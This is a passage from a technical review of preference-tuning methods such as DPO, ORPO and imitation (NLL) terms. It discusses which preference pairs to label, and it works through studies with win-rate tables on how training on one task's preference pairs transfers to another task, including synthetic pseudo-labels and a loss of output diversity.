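MixDPO's lead over DPO on Argilla-7k is large compared with the sampling error, but the method is sensitive to its settings on the full UltraFeedback dataset. With $\tau = 0.5$, about 7,400 pairs went to SFT and the length-controlled win rate was 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for DPO. The win rate fell to 6.5% with $\tau = 1$ and to 3.8% with $\tau = 1.5$, when about half of the pairs went to SFT. Pang, Zhu and colleagues also imitated rating errors by swapping the most difficult tenth of the pairs with the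 next most difficult tenth, which lowered the win rate to 8.7%, slightly below DPO's.

Adding an NLL term to every UltraFeedback pair did worse than DPO alone, with a length-controlled win rate of 4.3%. Liu and colleagues and Yuan, Yu and colleagues, however, found small gains on the same dataset. The weight on the NLL term may explain the difference. If Pang, Zhu and colleagues kept the weight of 1 from the mathematics recipe of Pang, Yuan and colleagues but used $\beta = 0.01$, then for a 200-token response the NLL term's gradient on the chosen response was as large as DPO's at the start of training. In the mathematics recipe, it was a tenth as large.

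Pang, Zhu and colleagues also trained with DPO on 2,000 pairs whose two responses had identical ratings. Llama's raw win rate fell from 10.2% to 6.3% when both responses were rated high and to 7.6% when both were rated low. Mistral improved slightly in both cases. Training on arbitrary preferences can therefore lower a model's win rate, even when the responses are good.

### Which pairs are worth paying for?

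A developer who can collect only a few labels can still generate many responses. Eight responses to one prompt make 28 possible pairs, so the developer has to choose which to label. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats this choice as an experimental design problem. It fixes the number of labels and looks for the sampling plan that most improves the policy DPO produces. Its results on sonnets and instruction following suggest that spreading labels over more prompts is better than collecting many for each.

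When the number of pairs is fixed, their quality can matter a lot. *AIR* (2025) started from Tülu 3's SFT model and improved the preference dataset in stages while keeping it at 14,000 pairs. Changing how the annotator rated the responses added 1.8 points to the average benchmark score, and choosing pairs with higher-rated responses added 1.6. The other changes were choosing pairs with moderate rating differences, mixing on-policy and off-policy responses, and using better prompts. All the changes together added 5.3 points.

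Selection can also shrink a large dataset without hurting performance. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) combined parts of five public datasets into UltraMix, which is 30% smaller than the Tülu preference set and scored higher across 14 benchmarks. UltraMix is still large, so the result does not show what selection achieves with a few hundred pairs. Razin and colleagues' 5% filter worked at a smaller scale, but only for the narrow goal of keeping refusals.

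Researchers disagree about which pairs to keep. Pairs of similar responses could be the most informative, because they force the model to learn fine distinctions, or the most harmful, because their labels are unreliable and they can cause likelihood displacement. *Less is More* (2025) compares selection strategies, including one that picks similar responses, on three datasets with a budget of 2,000 pairs each. Pang, Zhu and colleagues count *Less is More* among the works that favour pairs with a large margin. In their own experiments with 5,000 pairs from each difficulty level, DPO did best on the pairs with the largest rating differences, which supports favouring large margins.

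Any method for selecting response pairs should beat random selection. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), DPO on randomly selected response pairs improved the average of four benchmarks by 4.6 points, compared with 3.6 points for the original UltraFeedback pairs. If a method beats only the original pairs, its gain may come from newer responses or better labels rather than from its selection rule.

### Which problems can an imitation term address?

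**Overfitting.** An imitation term can keep the preferred response likely during repeated passes over a small dataset, when DPO alone might make both responses less likely. The model can still memorise that response, because supervised losses also overfit. When *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* trained GPT-2 to recognise questions with the same meaning, 40 passes over 2,830 examples ended with a loss of 0.03 on the training data and 0.77 on new data. With 283,000 examples and 8 passes, the losses were 0.20 and 0.28. Holding out some pairs and making fewer passes are more direct remedies, and a larger $\beta$ limits how far DPO goes to fit each pair.

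When preference labels are noisy, imitation does little harm if both responses are good and only their order is uncertain, as in Hiss and colleagues' arithmetic runs. MixDPO relies on this. If a bad response is mislabelled as the preferred one, the imitation term teaches the model to copy it. Preference labels do not show how good a response is in absolute terms, so a developer needs ratings or automatic checks to tell the two cases apart.

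The usual imitation term cannot widen the coverage of a small preference dataset, because it copies responses already in the pairs. The DPO+SFT baseline of Lee and colleagues suggests a way around this. A developer with 600 labelled pairs and 20,000 good answers to other prompts from the same task can apply the imitation term to those answers. The term's benefit depends on their quality, and the developer should also train on them alone to find out whether the preference pairs add anything.

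## What happens when the pairs come from another task?

A developer may have tens of thousands of preference pairs for one task but none for the task they care about. Whether training on those pairs helps depends on what the two tasks have in common. It also depends on the loss, because the margin loss and the imitation term transfer different things to the new task.

### How far away is the other task?

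| What changes | The pairs | The use | What could carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | safe and unsafe replies about cybercrime | requests about violence | nearly everything |
| Style | summaries of Reddit posts | summaries of news articles | what to include, but not the tone |
| Criterion | answers labelled for their format | answers judged on correctness | little, unless the two qualities go together |
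| Skill | better and worse computer code | questions of common sense | general habits, such as reading the question closely |

Real shifts often combine several of these changes. Corollary 5.8, the guarantee for new prompts, does not cover a new criterion.

The gradients suggest how the two parts of the loss would behave. Split each response's gradient into a component $s$ that both responses share, such as the vocabulary and tone of an engineering forum, and a remainder, so that $g_w = s + d_w$ and $g_l = s + d_l$. With $a = \beta\,\sigma(-m)$ as before, a step on the combined loss moves the parameters along

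$$a\,(g_w - g_l) + \lambda\, g_w = a\,(d_w - d_l) + \lambda\,(s + d_w)$$

The shared component $s$ drops out of the margin loss but stays in the imitation term. If $s$ is ten times as long as $d_w - d_l$, an imitation weight of a tenth of $a$ pushes the policy towards the other task's general style as hard as the margin loss pushes it towards the better answer. This helps if the model cannot yet answer such prompts at all, but may do harm if it already answers the target prompts well in a different style.

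### Training only on the other task

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained two pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, on one domain and tested them on another. They used three shifts:

- **Reddit to news.** The pairs are 92,000 human comparisons of summaries of informal Reddit posts. The test asks for summaries of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.
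- **Engineering to cooking.** The pairs are answers from a Reddit forum for engineers, and the test questions come from a forum for cooks.
- **Cybercrime to violence.** The pairs are 12,300 comparisons of replies to cybercrime prompts, labelled for safety. The test prompts concern violence and physical harm.

The study compared SFT with five preference objectives: DPO, ORPO, KTO, PPO and GRPO. Earlier sections covered DPO and ORPO. KTO learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm used in classic RLHF, and GRPO is a later algorithm that compares each sampled response with the average of its group. Only ORPO has an imitation term, since the study did not test DPO plus NLL.

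For the first two shifts, GPT-5-nano compared each answer with a reference answer from the dataset, so a win rate of 50% means the model's answers did as well as the references overall. The table shows win rates after training on Reddit data alone. Every preference run started from the SFT model.

| Training on Reddit data | Llama, Reddit | Llama, news | OLMo, Reddit | OLMo, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
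| none | 45.0% | 16.0% | 41.8% | 39.1% |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 43.1% | 39.0% |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 40.7% | 41.7% |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 40.9% | 39.6% |
| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 67.3% | 54.0% |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | 48.2% | 41.7% |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 51.1% | 42.8% |

Karouzos and colleagues measure transfer by the gap between the two domains. On Llama, that gap is 32 points for DPO and 4 for GRPO. They conclude that offline methods such as DPO fail to transfer without adaptation to the target domain.

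The news scores support a milder conclusion. DPO raised Llama's news score by 22 points over SFT, which put it almost level with GRPO and PPO. DPO's gap is wide because its Reddit score rose even more, by 30 points. PPO's gap of −15 points is partly the result of worse Reddit summaries, so it is not clear evidence of excellent transfer.

Three runs (DPO and KTO on Llama, and ORPO on OLMo) raised the Reddit score by more than 20 points over SFT. In each, 62% to 73% of that gain carried over to news. Most of what the models learned from the Reddit preferences therefore seems to apply to summarisation in general.

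The OLMo runs with DPO and KTO are a poor test of transfer because the Reddit score fell slightly, so there was no gain to transfer. The news score rose by only 2.7 points with DPO and 0.6 with KTO. The same Reddit pairs raised OLMo's Reddit score to 91.0% when the SFT stage used news instead, so the pairs themselves were not the problem. The study reports one score per configuration and no spread across repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of these results is due to instability.

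Both models also started without instruction tuning. Llama won only 16% of its news comparisons before training, so part of its later gain may come from learning to write a summary at all. Off-task pairs can help a model less, and harm it more, if it already summarises well.

#### Cooking advice from an engineer

Scores on the engineering and cooking questions stayed close together, which Karouzos and colleagues take as a sign that helpfulness is largely insensitive to the shift. But there was hardly any gain to transfer. After DPO on engineering pairs, Llama scored 61.5% on cooking, up from 61.4% for the untrained model, and OLMo scored 57.5%, up from 57.3%.

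ORPO did worse, with cooking win rates of 58.3% on Llama and 48.1% on OLMo. This may be partly because the reference answers are the ones forum users preferred, so a model that wrote exactly like the forum would win half its comparisons. Both untrained models already won more than half, so imitating forum answers would pull them back towards 50%.

The judge also missed a change in style. When a cook asked why recipes put vegetables under a roasting turkey, Llama trained with DPO on the engineering data explained how the vegetables soak up fat and prevent smoke and flare-ups. The answer is helpful, but it treats cooking as a problem of managing heat and fat.

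Karouzos and colleagues repeated the test with a judge instructed to penalise jargon that would be out of place on a cooking forum. Models trained only on engineering data lost three to four points. Based on the gradient argument, we would expect imitation to teach a shared style such as the engineers' way of writing. But the models could have learned that style from SFT on engineering answers rather than from DPO, and the experiment does not separate the two.

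Three annotators per domain compared 60 pairs of answers to check the ordinary judge. The judge agreed with individual annotators 62% to 80% of the time. The annotators agreed with one another 69% of the time on engineering and 77% on cooking, so the judge is about as reliable as a person with no special knowledge of either subject.

#### A new kind of harm

The shift from cybercrime to violence mostly changes the topic. The score is the share of replies that OpenAI's moderation tool does not flag. On the violence prompts, untrained Llama scored 32.9% and untrained OLMo scored 48.2%.

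Karouzos and colleagues found that KTO gave the best balance of safety and robustness among the methods that used no synthetic data. Training on a larger model's replies to the violence prompts brought near-perfect refusal rates. The larger model was instructed to decline harmful requests firmly and suggest safe alternatives, so its replies gave the smaller models a clear example to copy. The score measures only the absence of flagged content, so a vague or garbled reply also counts as safe.

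### Adding answers from the target task

Developers who lack preference pairs for a task often have ordinary examples of it. Karouzos and colleagues varied the SFT data and then ran DPO or ORPO on the same Reddit pairs. The table gives win rates on news.

| Data for the SFT stage | Llama: SFT only | then DPO | then ORPO | OLMo: SFT only | then DPO | then ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no SFT stage | 16.0% | 38.3% | 47.6% | 39.1% | 40.1% | 40.7% |
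| Reddit | 36.1% | 58.1% | 35.3% | 39.0% | 41.7% | 54.0% |
| Reddit and news | 57.3% | 68.5% | 57.0% | 40.4% | 66.9% | 56.6% |
| news | 54.9% | 56.8% | 57.1% | 38.2% | 60.4% | 43.7% |

For both models, the best result came from SFT on a mixture of Reddit and news summaries, followed by DPO on the Reddit pairs. The off-task pairs raised Llama's news score by 11 points and OLMo's by 26, so the preferences learned from Reddit transferred well once the model had been trained on news summaries. This is the study's most useful result for a developer without preference pairs for the target task, because the method requires only examples of that task and no new preference labels.

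When the SFT stage used news alone, DPO on Reddit pairs added only 2 points for Llama. Adding a short SFT stage on Reddit summaries just before DPO raised the final news score from 56.8% to 65.6% and the Reddit score from 67.8% to 91.9%. The Reddit pairs are off-policy, and the extra stage brings the reference model closer to their text, much as Rafailov and colleagues recommend. This explanation fits OLMo less closely, because DPO worked well on Reddit without the extra stage.

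The order of SFT stages had a surprisingly large effect. SFT on news and then Reddit gave Llama a news score of 56.4%, while the reverse order gave 35.2%. Karouzos and colleagues think the late switch to news damaged what the model had learned about summarising. But SFT on news alone scored 54.9%, and it is odd that training on Reddit first would lower that by about 20 points. The result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

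#### Did ORPO's imitation term help?

ORPO and DPO each scored higher on news in four of the table's eight comparisons, and DPO was ahead by about 5 points on average. The table shows no consistent advantage for imitation. ORPO also lacks a reference model, so a difference between the two methods could come from that or from the imitation term.

Karouzos and colleagues weighted ORPO's preference term at 0.1, as Hong and colleagues did for Mistral, so the imitation term had ten times its weight. When ORPO followed an SFT stage, it changed Llama's score by at most 2.2 points in either domain, much as more SFT would if the model had little left to learn from it.

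That stability is mildly reassuring about off-task imitation, since training with ORPO to copy Reddit summaries did not erase what the models had just learned from SFT on news. Llama's news score rose slightly, from 54.9% to 57.1%, and OLMo's also rose. But summarising Reddit posts is similar to summarising news articles, and imitating unrelated text could have a different effect.

ORPO was designed to run without a separate SFT stage. Used that way on Llama, it beat DPO alone by 9 points on news but trailed it by 21 on Reddit. ORPO directly trains the base model to imitate good summaries, which DPO alone does not. DPO after ordinary SFT on Reddit did better than both, with 58.1%. A separate imitation stage can evidently work at least as well as an imitation term in the preference loss.

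### Synthetic pairs and a favourable yardstick

The highest scores came from pseudo-labels, which are preference pairs that a stronger model helps to create. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct summarised each news article. Its summary became the preferred response, and the dataset's reference summary became the rejected one. Both SFT and the preference stage used this synthetic data.

| Training on synthetic news data | Llama, news | OLMo, news |
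|---|---|---|
| SFT on the preferred summaries | 83.37% | 70.54% |
| the same SFT, then DPO | 78.50% | 72.26% |
| the same SFT, then KTO | 83.01% | 70.16% |
| the same SFT, then ORPO | 82.38% | 71.45% |

Plain SFT gave Llama its best result. Running DPO on the matching pairs afterwards lowered its score by nearly 5 points but raised OLMo's by almost 2. On cooking questions, no offline preference objective changed either model's SFT score by more than 1.5 points, so comparing the larger model's answers with the rejected ones added almost nothing once the models had learned to copy those answers.

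The scoring method favours these runs because the final score is a win rate against the reference summaries, and summaries of that kind are the rejected ones in the synthetic pairs. When Karouzos and colleagues gave the judge 200 of the synthetic news pairs, it preferred the larger model's summary in 96.5% of them. A student could therefore score very high just by copying the larger model, while a student that learned to write exactly like CNN and the Daily Mail would score 50%.

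DPO's drop on Llama may have the same cause as the squeezing effect. After SFT on the synthetic summaries, the student would rarely write anything like the dataset's terse highlights, which are the rejected responses. Lowering their probability further teaches the student little and can disturb its other outputs. This is a conjecture, because the study does not report the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses.

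#### Was it the stronger teacher or the right task?

In the synthetic news pairs, unlike the Reddit pairs, a stronger model wrote the preferred responses and the prompts come from the target task. To separate the effects of these two differences, Karouzos and colleagues had the same model generate data in the source domain, trained on that data with DPO, and tested on news as before.

| Pairs used with DPO on Llama | News win rate |
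|---|---|
| human comparisons of Reddit summaries | 58.09% |
| the teacher's responses, source domain | 62.88% |
| the teacher's responses, news domain | 78.50% |

Changing the teacher accounts for about 5 points and changing the domain for almost 16. The number of examples is unlikely to explain the second difference. Llama trained on a tenth of the synthetic news data scored 77.1% with DPO and 83.7% with SFT, and the SFT score was slightly higher than with the full set. That tenth is about 28,700 examples, which is still large by the standards of the last section, so the result doesn't show that a few hundred synthetic pairs would be enough.

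Pseudo-labelling avoids off-task training rather than making it work. The pairs are on-task but off-policy, and the developer gets them by running the larger model instead of collecting human labels.

#### Every article in the same template

The synthetic data also made the summaries much more alike. For each of 500 news articles, Karouzos and colleagues had Llama write 16 summaries and measured how much they differed in meaning. A score of 0 would indicate no measurable difference in meaning among the 16.

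| Training data | SFT | DPO | ORPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| SFT on Reddit and news, Reddit pairs | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| SFT on news, Reddit pairs | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| synthetic news data | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

With synthetic data, variety had already vanished after SFT, so the preference loss did not cause the collapse. On Reddit data, DPO reduced variety more than ORPO did. The mass-covering behaviour of imitation could explain this difference, but so could other differences between the objectives.

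Low variety among summaries of one article is not obviously a fault, since they all describe the same events, but a shared template across different articles is more worrying. After training on synthetic data, Llama used nearly the same template to summarise articles on food trends, a Greek island and video technology in football, first stating what the article discusses and then what its author thinks. An exact search found this pattern in about 10% of Llama's summaries and 10.5% of the teacher's, compared with about 0.2% for both the human references and the Reddit-trained model.

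The model had learned its teacher's habits instead of the conventions of news writing, and this was not visible in the judge's win rate. Developers who use an imitation term with synthetic answers should expect the same problem and read a sample of outputs from different prompts side by side.

### A new answer format

In *Metis-SPECS*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) directly compared DPO with and without an imitation term under a shift in answer format. They wanted a good starting point for later reinforcement learning of models that work with images and text. They trained a model on reasoning tasks that required a particular answer format, using DPO, SFT on the preferred responses, or a weighted sum of the two, and tested it with both that format and a different one.

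To combine the two results, they defined a Generalization Factor. Let $G_{\text{same}}$ be the gain over the untrained model when the format is the same, and $G_{\text{new}}$ the gain when it is new. Then

$$\Gamma = \frac{(1+b^2)\,G_{\text{same}}\,G_{\text{new}}}{b^2\,G_{\text{same}} + G_{\text{new}}}$$

This is the F-score from information retrieval, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller of its two inputs. Chen and colleagues set $b = 2$ to give more weight to the new format. With invented gains, it behaves as follows:

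| Gain, same format | Gain, new format | Generalization Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.25 |

The measure works as intended in the first two rows. The last row has the highest factor even though training did harm, because dividing one negative gain by another gives a positive number. The factor is safe to use only when both gains are positive, which isn't guaranteed when the pairs are truly off-task.

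SFT learned fastest when the format stayed the same but did poorly when it changed. DPO learned more slowly but adapted better to the new format. Training on the sum of the two losses generalised best overall. The difference between SFT and DPO grew as training continued.

The shift in this test is narrow, since only the answer's format changes. The pairs that Chen and colleagues built for their full method show why imitation might be harmless in such a case. The same base model generated the preferred responses after some reinforcement learning. Both responses in a pair reach the correct answer, but the rejected one has missing or malformed markers around its reasoning and answer. The shared component $s$ is therefore mostly sound reasoning that the model will need, and an imitation term that reinforces it does no damage, whatever format the next prompt requires. With pairs from another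 task, $s$ could be something the model should not learn.

The full method includes a final round of reinforcement learning, which makes the imitation term's contribution harder to isolate. On MEGA-Bench, a broad test of image-and-text tasks, the original model scored 35.07 and the full method scored 39.17. A version that used reinforcement learning without the preference stage scored 37.96.

### From code to common sense

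The gap between training and testing is much larger when the pairs cover one skill and the tests measure another. *When Data is the Algorithm* took two models that had already gone through SFT on the same general instruction data and trained them with plain DPO on each of five public datasets, keeping the training settings fixed. One dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs, contains only programming problems, so its effects on other tasks show what happens to skills that appear in no pair.

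| Test | Llama-3.1-8B before | after code pairs | Qwen-2.5-7B before | after code pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 57.93 | 70.68 | 72.66 | 84.54 |
| HumanEval+ (stricter tests) | 43.29 | 50.61 | 55.85 | 65.49 |
| ARC-C (science questions) | 54.95 | 45.05 | 59.22 | 59.56 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 60.41 | 53.38 | 60.85 | 61.22 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 76.40 | 69.93 | 73.17 | 70.48 |
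| IFEval (instructions) | 72.45 | 69.90 | 68.06 | 71.05 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 46.84 | 56.15 | 51.64 | 52.10 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 76.19 | 76.35 | 71.27 | 72.24 |
| Average of all 12 tests outside programming | 50.00 | 48.41 | 55.27 | 55.30 |

Training on the code pairs raised both models' programming scores by 7 to 13 points. Outside programming, Llama lost 10 points on science questions and 6 to 7 on each common-sense test, while Qwen lost little, mainly on WinoGrande. Both models were trained on the same pairs with the same loss, so a developer can't judge the risk of off-task pairs from the dataset alone.

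Averages can hide this kind of damage. Llama's average score over all 14 tests rose from 50.09 to 50.16, because gains in programming offset the losses elsewhere.

Wrong labels are an unlikely cause. A separate reward model agreed with only 70% to 80% of the labels in the other four datasets, but with a larger share of the code labels. The similarity of the responses is a more likely cause. In some pairs, both responses contain code that does the same thing, and Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs a model represents as alike can shift probability to unrelated outputs. Checking whether this happened here would require measuring the probabilities of both responses during training.

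An imitation term on the code pairs would not have protected the science answers directly, because no science question appears in the loss.

General chat pairs did less harm. After DPO on UltraFeedback, where about half of the prompts are requests for information, Llama's MATH score rose from 12.08 to 18.81 and its HumanEval score from 57.93 to 61.59. HelpSteer, another dataset of helpful answers, raised the same scores by 2.8 and 1.2 points. Both datasets contain some mathematics and code, so neither is a clean case of transfer.

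In Liu and colleagues' Gemma experiment, RPO scored higher than DPO on GSM8K. Unless the training pairs contained little mathematics, that lead is not evidence that the imitation term helps with transfer to another task.

### Labels that stop working elsewhere

Preferences learned from one dataset can fail to transfer to another, even when the prompts look alike. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studied strong reward models trained on a weaker model's preference labels, which could appear successful on data like their training set but fail on other preference datasets. The paper presents evidence that this training can shift the strong model towards features peculiar to the source data and away from more widely useful ones.

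These are reward models, but a DPO policy also contains an implicit reward, which a developer could check with a few dozen labelled pairs from the target task. If the log-ratios rank those pairs no better than chance, the policy has not learned a preference that applies to that task. Held-out pairs from the original dataset would not reveal the problem.

Transfer between languages raises a similar question, because the criterion may stay the same while nearly every token changes. Karouzos and colleagues worked only in English and left other languages for future work.

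### A test for the imitation term

No comparison in this section isolates the effect of the imitation term when the pairs come from an unrelated task. ORPO and DPO also differ in their use of a reference model, Chen and colleagues changed only a format, and the code-pair experiment used no imitation. Hiss and colleagues' runs with random rankings show the effect of uninformative labels, but the problems were on-task.

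A cleaner test would start from a chat model that already performs well on the target task, since general improvement in an untrained model can mask damage. Training the chat model on code pairs with DPO alone would show how much the margin loss harms its science answers, for example. Adding an NLL term on the preferred programs would show whether off-task imitation reduces or increases that harm. Repeating both runs with shuffled labels would separate the effect of the preference labels from the effect of training on the text.

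Another run should apply the NLL term to the model's own earlier answers to science questions. This is closer to RPO's theory and, like an explicit KL penalty on unlabelled target prompts, would need no labels for the target task. If only this version protected the science answers, the usual practice of imitating the preferred response in each pair would be the wrong choice for off-task data.
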